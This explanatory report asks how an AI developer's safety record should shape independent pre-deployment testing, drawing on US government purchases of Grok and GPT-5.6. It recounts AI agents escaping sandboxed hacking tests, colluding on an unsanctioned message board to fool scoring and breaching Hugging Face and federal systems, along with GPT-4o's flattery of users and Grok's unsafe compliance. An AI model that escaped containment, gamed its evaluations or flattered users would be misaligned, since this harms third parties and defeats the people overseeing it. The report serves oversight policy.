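# Using an AI developer's safety record to decide how much independent testing its models need before deployment

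## What is being decided, and by whom?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, and its safety record is what people know about how its earlier models went wrong and how the company responded. Government agencies, businesses, regulators and insurers can use that record when deciding how much independent testing a new model needs before anyone relies on it.

In a typical case, an agency wants to give its staff a new model. It has a handful of people who can test the model, a few weeks to do it, and some knowledge of the supplier's last two models, perhaps only from the news. It cannot test every model as deeply as possible. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,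 2026) proposes four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, that range from a few weeks with limited access to continuous verification, and says the upper two are not yet feasible. Because testers' time is scarce, an extra week on one developer's model is a week less for another's. The agency has to decide how the supplier's record should affect the amount of testing its new model gets.

### Developer, model and deployed system

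Brundage and colleagues define a developer as any company that trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is not a developer under this definition, and neither is the agency that uses the product.

The model is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. People usually use it as part of a deployed system, which also includes the standing instructions that accompany every conversation (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, tools the model can operate, any memory of earlier conversations, and monitoring. Relaxing a filter or switching on a new tool can materially change the risk even when the model is unchanged.

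A failure can belong to any or all of the three. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is detailed enough to show where the fault lay.

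Part of the fault lay in the model. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Part may have lain in the deployed system, since the memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The quickest remedy was also a change to the deployed system, a new system prompt that reduced much of the problem before the older model was restored. Much of the fault lay with the developer. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, trial users liked the update, and the company released it.

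The difference matters to a later buyer. A badly weighted training signal may be gone from the next model, and a buyer who runs the model in its own software without a memory feature would have avoided the part of the problem involving memory. But a habit of overruling testers when the user numbers look good would affect every later model until the company dropped it, as OpenAI promised to do.

### Incidents, near misses and guardrail failures

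An incident is an event in which a model contributed to harm or to a breach of security or law. A near miss is a situation that could have led to an incident but did not. The distinction is standard in safety engineering; the glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) separates the two by whether the event resulted in a loss.

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful output or taking harmful action, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A guardrail failure occurs when a model, in use or in a test, does what its guardrails were meant to prevent. If a tester persuades a model to write working malware, that is a guardrail failure but not a near miss or an incident. If a customer gets the same code and never runs it, that is also a near miss. If the customer uses it to attack a hospital, that is also an incident. Incidents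 can happen without a guardrail failure when nobody had thought to add a guardrail.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they disagree on whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD, whose definition many others borrow, counts only events that led to harm. So does the EU AI Act, whose "serious incident" requires, for example, a death, serious damage to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm" events. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, mostly requires harm but makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring. The exception applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke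 it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that met these conditions but hurt nobody could therefore add a reportable event to its developer's record in California but not under the EU definition.

There is also no agreed way to count incidents. A fault that recurs in a thousand conversations could count as one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and until someone solves it, comparing two developers' incident totals alone means very little.

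Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and guardrails before its release, or before a particular buyer starts using it. An agency's evaluation can therefore be pre-deployment even if the model has already been on sale for months.

### Who decides, and what they can demand

Government purchasers can decline to buy or can make testing a condition of the contract. US contracting officers already have to judge a supplier's past, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards* requires a supplier to have a satisfactory performance record, among other things, to qualify for a contract.

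Private companies have the same power in principle, but a small customer has little hope of getting unpublished test results from a large developer. Many rely on reputation instead. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that people who build software on AI models often trust the name of the company that supplies the model. One participant, explaining why many choose Meta, said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". These customers are already using a developer's record informally, and doing so leads them to think less about the model.

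Regulators can require developers to do things that customers can only request. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary federal framework for testing the most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework, so other buyers cannot copy it.

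Insurers cannot compel developers to do anything, but they can charge a developer or its customers more, narrow the cover, or refuse to cover AI-related harm at all. Some already refuse, according to Brundage and colleagues, because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. Verified information about individual developers would give insurers a reason to treat careful developers differently from careless ones.

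### Who tests

The developer tests its model first, and no outsider has as much access to the model or knows as much about how it was made. Brundage and colleagues still give two good reasons not to rely on the developer's tests alone. Developers cannot foresee everything that will happen to their systems outside the company, and they have a commercial interest in finishing the tests quickly and finding the model safe. The GPT-4o update is a fair example of the first problem, and it did not require bad faith from anyone.

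Self-testing also makes developers hard to compare. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that Google's documentation for its Gemini model mentioned more frequent refusals but gave no rates, and that the documentation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, contained no safety evaluation. Those models are now old, but the difficulty remains wherever each developer picks its own tests and decides how much of the results to publish.

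Developers also hire outside evaluators. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's terms for them. Evaluators get early versions of a model and, where the work calls for it, versions with fewer safety measures or access to the model's written reasoning. They sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

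Strictly, an independent evaluator is a tester with no financial or managerial dependence on the developer. A firm that takes the developer's money and needs its permission to publish does not quite meet that definition, even if its staff are honest. Its findings may be sound, but readers cannot tell what, if anything, the developer had removed before publication.

It also matters what the evaluator did. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming the developer's own tests, examining the model by different methods, and lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. An evaluator who re-runs the developer's tests and gets the same numbers has shown that the numbers are right, but someone has to examine the model with their own methods to find out whether the developer chose the right tests.

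Public institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and CAISSI, come closest to real independence. CAISSI (earlier called CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Brundage and colleagues recount that the institutes' pre-deployment tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release. CAISSI also helps make tools for buyers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one of these, DualChem, a test from Scale AI that is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

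The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) takes a harsher view of the overall situation, arguing that nobody lets carmakers, toymakers or drug companies certify their own products, yet claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given the work of the two institutes. But the complaint is mostly fair, because developers can still strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that needs inside information.

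### Three uses of a record

A buyer's bluntest response to a poor record is to exclude the developer. US purchasing law has a version of this. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contracting officer must presume that a supplier with recent serious deficiencies in contract performance is unfit, unless the causes were beyond its control or it has taken appropriate corrective action. The officer normally cannot judge a supplier fit or unfit just because it has no performance history. The rule is only a loose analogy for AI safety, because a developer can meet every term of a contract with a model that misbehaves.

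A record can also set the depth of testing, meaning how long it lasts, who does it and how much access the testers get. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models includes a similar idea. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to consider serious incidents when they assess a model, and to broaden or deepen the assessment if the results warrant it. Under the code, developers adjust their own scrutiny, but a buyer or regulator could apply the same logic from outside.

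The record can also help testers choose what to test for. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Any buyer could have added them to its own list the same week, for every developer's models. This use requires the least trust in the record, because the buyer only has to accept that what went wrong once might go wrong again, without judging whether the company is careless.

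Buyers do not always exclude a developer with a bad safety record. US agencies, for example, bought xAI's Grok despite xAI's record. A buyer that chooses to go ahead still has to decide how deeply to test the model and what to look for.

### Two intuitions about past conduct

Many people think past conduct is obviously the best evidence available. The same staff, working under the same commercial pressure and with much the same launch procedures, will probably produce models with faults related to those of earlier models. Tests have also become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Much of a developer's safety record comes from real use, which includes attacks and odd requests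 that no tester thought of.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models, because a model's properties are a poor basis for deciding when the rules apply. One of their examples is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that singled out models by the amount of computing used in training. This is a good argument for looking at the company, but it doesn't show that a company's past conduct predicts its future conduct. They suggest applying the rules based on something like annual research spending, which can be as high at a reckless firm as at a careful one.

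The opposite intuition is that every model is new and has to be judged on its own tests. Developers change the training data, training methods and guardrails between versions, and a more capable model can fail in ways its predecessor could not. The GPT-4o case also supports this view. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, so a buyer relying on the model's behaviour up to that April would have had little warning.

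Relying on a safety record may also be unfair. The record depends on how much people have used a developer's models, in what settings, and how diligently anyone reported the failures. A new company has almost no record, so it could look spotless or suspect for no good reason. A developer that publishes a frank account of its mistakes, as OpenAI did here, gives its critics material that a more secretive rival would keep to itself.

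The disagreement is about how much carries over from one model to the next and how much a few weeks of testing can find. The developer's record adds little if nearly everything changes between models and the tests are good, but ignoring it would be foolish if the company's habits persist and the tests miss a lot. Even someone who would judge each model only by its own tests has to decide which tests to run, and the developer's past failures are an obvious place to start.

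## What have government buyers done when a developer's record was poor?

The US government has gone ahead with two developers after serious failures: OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. Grok's failures happened in public, in the product on sale, and several government teams examined it and wrote down their concerns. OpenAI's worst failure happened inside its own test systems, and federal staff could already use one of the models involved before OpenAI noticed the problem.

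### What officials knew before they bought Grok

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration, before xAI had a Pentagon contract. Its staff had trouble tracing the data behind the model, and they thought that its guardrails were weak and that it fell short of federal standards for responsible AI. They also thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own model to find faults). Much of what outsiders know about these concerns comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the reviews.

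In November 2024 the US National Security Agency carried out a classified review of several language models. The agency concluded that Grok raised security concerns that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok as a result.

In some ways the NSA's review was what a buyer would want. The agency had no stake in xAI and examined Grok alongside rival models, so its finding was about Grok in particular and not language models in general. But the review was classified, which made it little use to most civilian agencies, and it went out of date. By August 2025 other officials were evaluating Grok 3 and Grok 4, both newer than anything on sale when the NSA did its work. The review was still decent evidence about how xAI built its models in 2024, but weaker evidence about the model the Pentagon was about to buy.

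### The posts of July 2025, and two buyers

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users on Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and blamed an update to a code path, which suggests a fault in the software around the model. Musk said instead that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

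A buyer should care which explanation is right. An agency running Grok in its own system might never encounter a fault in the software that connected it to X, but the agency would still have a problem if the model itself complies too readily with users. Both explanations could be true, and it would have been sensible to have a tester examine them separately that summer.

In the same month, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had earlier turned Grok down, still announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The ceiling did not vary with the companies' records. NBC News reported that xAI was a late addition and lacked the reputation or track record that usually leads to such contracts, a remark Senator Elizabeth Warren later quoted to the Pentagon.

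In DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, experts were unsure who would test the models. The Pentagon had recently cut back its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the experts did not know whether its AI office still employed anyone to work on responsible AI. The Pentagon did still have a responsible AI team, which later wrote memos about Grok. No contracting records were public. In September 2025, Warren sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dozens of questions about the xAI deal and asked for answers by the 24th. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department replies to members of Congress directly.

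The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, initially behaved differently. Its staff met xAI on 4 June, and an xAI service agreement on a reseller's website carried a GSA approval dated 26 June. The deal apparently collapsed after the posts appeared. Wired reported this in August, citing two people who believed the posts were the reason. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* found that Grok was also missing from USAi, a new GSA platform where federal staff can try models from several developers. GSA never confirmed a connection to the posts. The agency said that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination", and that it was applying the same due diligence to every supplier.

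Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, had explained the agency's procedure to FedScoop earlier that month. GSA runs a family of models through a set of evaluations, and a safety board then considers whether the results meet its standards. GSA planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. This was a more definite process than the Pentagon had described, but nothing in Whitman's account suggested that a developer with safety problems in July would face more tests than one without them.

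By the end of October GSA had made Grok available across federal agencies. In *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, Branch (2025) argued that this broke the administration's own rules, which require government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Branch is an advocate who works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that was asking the White House budget office to suspend Grok. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed in Senate testimony that Grok's antisemitic answers were the type of behaviour the rules were meant to prevent. Branch also wanted the budget office to publish any safety tests behind GSA's decision.

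### The images of January 2026

In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. According to a letter from Warren (2026), researchers estimated that it produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. The European Union, India and Malaysia opened inquiries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation and ordered xAI to stop.

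xAI restricted the image tools to paying customers and said it had added safeguards. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, replied that several independent tests had found the problem persisting, especially on Grok's own website and app. If so, xAI had fixed one route to the model and left others open. That is worse news for a buyer than the original fault, because an agency has to rely on the developer's repairs for as long as it uses the model.

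The Pentagon could fairly have answered that it was not buying an image generator, and that staff who want help summarising documents may never use the feature that failed. But in August 2025 the BBC had also found hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations in Google's search results, which was much more relevant to the Pentagon's work. Warren's letter raised this too, although the images got most of the attention.

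While regulators were opening investigations, Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's model inside the Defense Department's network. He described a plan to put leading AI models on all of the department's unclassified and classified networks. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had launched the month before and initially centred on Google's Gemini, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*.

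### What the government's own testers said

By February 2026 a GSA team that studies AI had sent the agency's senior officials a report on Grok. The Wall Street Journal quoted the report's main conclusion, that Grok's failures were not limited to unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". An unguarded configuration is presumably one without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product adds. The finding fits Musk's remark about compliance and makes it less likely that one faulty update was to blame. It also means that an agency that builds Grok into its own software has to add the missing guardrails and test whether they work.

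GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, and they did. But Grok itself stayed off the platform, largely because of safety concerns, and the site offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Gruenbaum, speaking for GSA, told the newspaper that the agency evaluates models rigorously, had "followed established procedures" and would keep xAI "on schedule". That last phrase probably refers to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's list of approved suppliers, not a timetable. If so, GSA was willing to let other agencies buy a model that it would not put on its own test platform.

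People at the Pentagon who had reviewed Grok said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model relies on. The team under Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, had sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met the government's ethical standards. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

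Later that month the Pentagon and xAI agreed on the use of Grok in classified systems. At the time, Google and OpenAI were approved only for unclassified work. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department was excited to have "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies" on board, a statement that did not address the model's safety. The newspaper's sources suggested more practical motives. xAI had accepted terms, which Anthropic had refused, allowing the military to use Grok for any lawful purpose. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. These may be good reasons to want a model, but they are not evidence that the concerns of the NSA, GSA and Johnson's team had been resolved.

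In a letter of 9 February published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), six senators asked Hegseth whether the department had reviewed Grok's past incidents and compared it with other models before announcing its plans. They requested a reply by 2 March. Warren wrote again on 15 March, after the classified agreement, and requested a reply by 30 March. She asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI address each concern from the NSA and GSA, and whether Grok had gone through the test and evaluation process that she called typical of all other defence purchases. The Pentagon says it answers such letters privately, so it may have replied to both. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the military tested Grok in depth, tested it lightly or relied on xAI's assurances.

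Grok's most visible government use came later, on 29 September 2026, when the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, said that Gemini and Grok power it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). GSA runs the site.

The GSA team's report warned about unguarded configurations, and America.gov is a guarded one, so this may not contradict the report. The site draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer. It also began refusing political questions within hours of its launch, after giving the Associated Press the answer that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome of the 2020 election. Evidently, someone can add restrictions to the site quickly. It is unclear whether GSA tested Grok again for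 this job, or how the site divides the work between its two models. These questions will matter more in 2027, when the site is due to let people apply for services such as Medicare and passports.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, and turned off some guardrails because refusals would hide the models' hacking ability. The test systems were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got out and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data.

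OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system.

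The investigators were fairly independent, but they disclosed some limits. They took no payment, although they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They spent six days at the company and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but said that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

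OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs. In May, agents in training started leaving one another messages, and some reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. They advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A buyer would have wanted to know about these events more than almost anything else in OpenAI's record, but they were not public until August.

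### Federal staff get GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, was also the most advanced in a family that OpenAI was about to sell. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* described the government release as coming weeks after the attack. But the dates in the same report show that most federal customers could use the models earlier, and that the release and the attack overlapped.

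| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Government access |
|---|---|---|
| Late June | Staff see an alert about agents in a hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI shows GPT-5.6 to selected partners and deals with the US government over it |
| 5–8 July | Staff find a compromised internal service, repair it and restart; agents reach the internet | |
| 9–10 July | Agents are still active, and OpenAI does not know what they are doing | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public, then to federal customers a day later |
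| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices, begins containment and tells the public | |
| Late July | | Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services get GPT-5.6 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | |
| 10 September | | GSA and OpenAI announce a new agreement running to the end of 2028 |

On 10 July, no agency could have responded to the break-in, because it had not happened yet. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. The Department of Health and Human Services is a better test of how buyers react, since it got the models around the time of the disclosure or shortly after, and the September agreement is a better test still.

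The government tested GPT-5.6 before its public release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre did the testing and that the administration then lifted its restrictions on the model. A White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed permission, saying that companies decide on their own releases and that any government testing is voluntary. The testing came before the disclosure, so it cannot have been a response to it.

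Federal customers got the models under an authorisation that OpenAI already held. FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services for the US government, had cleared ChatGPT Enterprise in April for controlled but unclassified information (OpenAI, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that such a certification applies to the cloud service. OpenAI could therefore add a new model to the service and offer it to agencies a day after its public release. This arrangement makes sense if the worry is how the service stores data, but much less sense if the worry is what the model might do.

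Nextgov/FCW mentioned no extra test between the break-in and the rollout at the health department, and there is no public sign of one elsewhere. The strongest official reaction was a remark on 23 July by the FedRAMP director, Pete Waterman, about how AI developers secure their testing. He said of any company that took such an approach, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", but agencies kept their access.

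### Did the break-in call for more testing?

The incident was arguably weak evidence of the risk to government buyers, because an agency using ChatGPT Enterprise to draft letters was in a very different position from a researcher running thousands of agents on hacking tasks. The activity came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a short post about the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were running without the guardrails that customers get, and OpenAI says those guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

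But 5% of a very large attack still matters, and nobody outside OpenAI had published a check of the claim about the guardrails, which the investigators' terms did not cover. GPT-5.6's suitability for federal work depended a good deal on that claim. The Commerce Department's testing centre or the health department could have checked it with fairly little effort by giving the model, in the form agencies actually use, a task it could not complete within its permissions and seeing whether it stopped. The missed alerts reflect on OpenAI's monitoring rather than any one model, so they would count against the next model as well, at least until OpenAI could show that its repairs worked.

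In September, by contrast, GSA reached a new agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), published two weeks after the incident reports, announced free licences and half-price usage for 27 months. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, noted that the previous deal was due to expire at the end of the month, so GSA had an opportunity to ask for something in return. OpenAI's announcement also covered training, spending controls, easier access to its tools for cyber defenders, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, but did not mention testing of new models as a condition.

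More of OpenAI's record became public less than three weeks after GSA announced the new agreement. On 28 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's agents had also targeted federal agencies. Some government departments were therefore both customers of OpenAI and targets of its agents.

California reacted most strongly, although it was not the buyer. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during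 testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and any profits from the alleged violations.

No court has ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His point about disclosure is fair, since other developers may have had similar incidents and published less. But if the complaint's figures are right, an official who read everything OpenAI had made public would have known about at most a third of these incidents.

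### Warnings with nowhere to go

Officials had several warnings about Grok. The NSA had one by the end of 2024, the July posts were front-page news, and by February 2026 the GSA team and Johnson's office had both sent theirs to more senior officials. Each warning reached people who could act on it, but none of them had to take any particular action. Branch points out that White House guidance already allowed agencies to suspend an AI system when new evidence revealed risks they could not adequately reduce. Short of suspension, no rule required another month of testing, a particular test or a different tester after a finding like the NSA's. GSA's new contract terms for AI, described on 1 October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), came after all of these purchases.

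A rule might not have changed the result. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms, xAI was willing, and officials determined to buy can usually get around a testing requirement. The obstacle with OpenAI was more mundane. The break-in became public after the models were already in use, and the federal authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise did not need renewing when the model inside it changed. Even a strict rule would have had no effect on 10 July, but it could have made a difference in September, when GSA had the incident reports and an expiring contract to renegotiate.

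## What does a developer's record contain, and what is missing from it?

No one keeps a complete safety record for any AI developer. A buyer has to assemble one from public databases, reports to regulators, the developer's own announcements, outside investigations, lawsuits and leaks, and much will still be missing. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Many had not become public. Not all of them should be called incidents, because the total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of them. Still, the published cases are clearly a small, non-random sample.

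### Public incident databases

Anyone can search public databases for a company's name for free. The AI Incident Database mostly collects press reports. One of its records on Grok, for instance, reproduces The Wall Street Journal's article about the warnings inside the US government. The database makes the article easier to find, but it lacks what the reporters could not get, such as the NSA's classified review.

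The OECD runs an AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries. On 6 August 2026 it listed both *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing*. The two entries appear to describe the same break-in, so anyone counting entries would count it twice against Meta.

The monitor also has an entry called *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. A buyer might want to know about that, but it is a management decision rather than something a model did. Another entry, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data*, concerns a flaw that could have let attackers steal company data. Researchers found it, Google patched it, and the summary mentions no victim, yet the monitor's explanation describes the flaw as having led to harm. These databases are useful for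 finding cases to read about, but a buyer should not compare developers by their number of entries.

### Reports the law requires

The EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes the basic duty, and Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how developers who sign the code of practice will meet it.

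| Rules | What the developer has to report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
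| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the EU code, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even indirectly. The initial report has to give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and what the developer has done or recommends. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps its documentation for at least five years.

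Under this commitment, a developer has to report patterns in its monitoring data, such as data on near misses, only if they are plausibly connected to a serious incident. A developer with a hundred near misses and no serious incident would have nothing to report, although a buyer would want to know about the near misses.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes Commitment 9. The AI Act's reporting duty still applies to companies that haven't signed, but they have not promised to follow the code's timetable.

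The American laws cover less. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer in the way described earlier. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into a company and stole a customer list, that would usually not count as any of these.

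New York borrowed much of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. The main difference is reporting speed, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. But a quick report can lack detail. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists four items for the reporting form, none of which is the root cause: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

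Buyers cannot see most of these reports. EU reports go to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and to national authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts reports from employees and incident reports from California's public records law. California's emergency services office is due to publish yearly summaries from 2027, but only in anonymous, aggregated form. New York's annual reports start in 2028, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

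California's exemption limits only what the state has to release. It does not stop a developer from giving a buyer a copy, so a large customer could ask for one. Regulators may also be getting too little information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, says that California will need to make sure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

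### What developers publish themselves

Developers know the most about their own failures, but they differ greatly in how much they publish. A fault at one of their suppliers in 2026 allows an unusually good comparison. Test systems at Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used the connection to break into real organisations.

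*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July, but the public heard about it in stages. Anthropic published a long account on 30 July. Meta confirmed its break-in about a week later, in a statement that *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls "very brief and vague". Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with reporting it first. Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, but only after The Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

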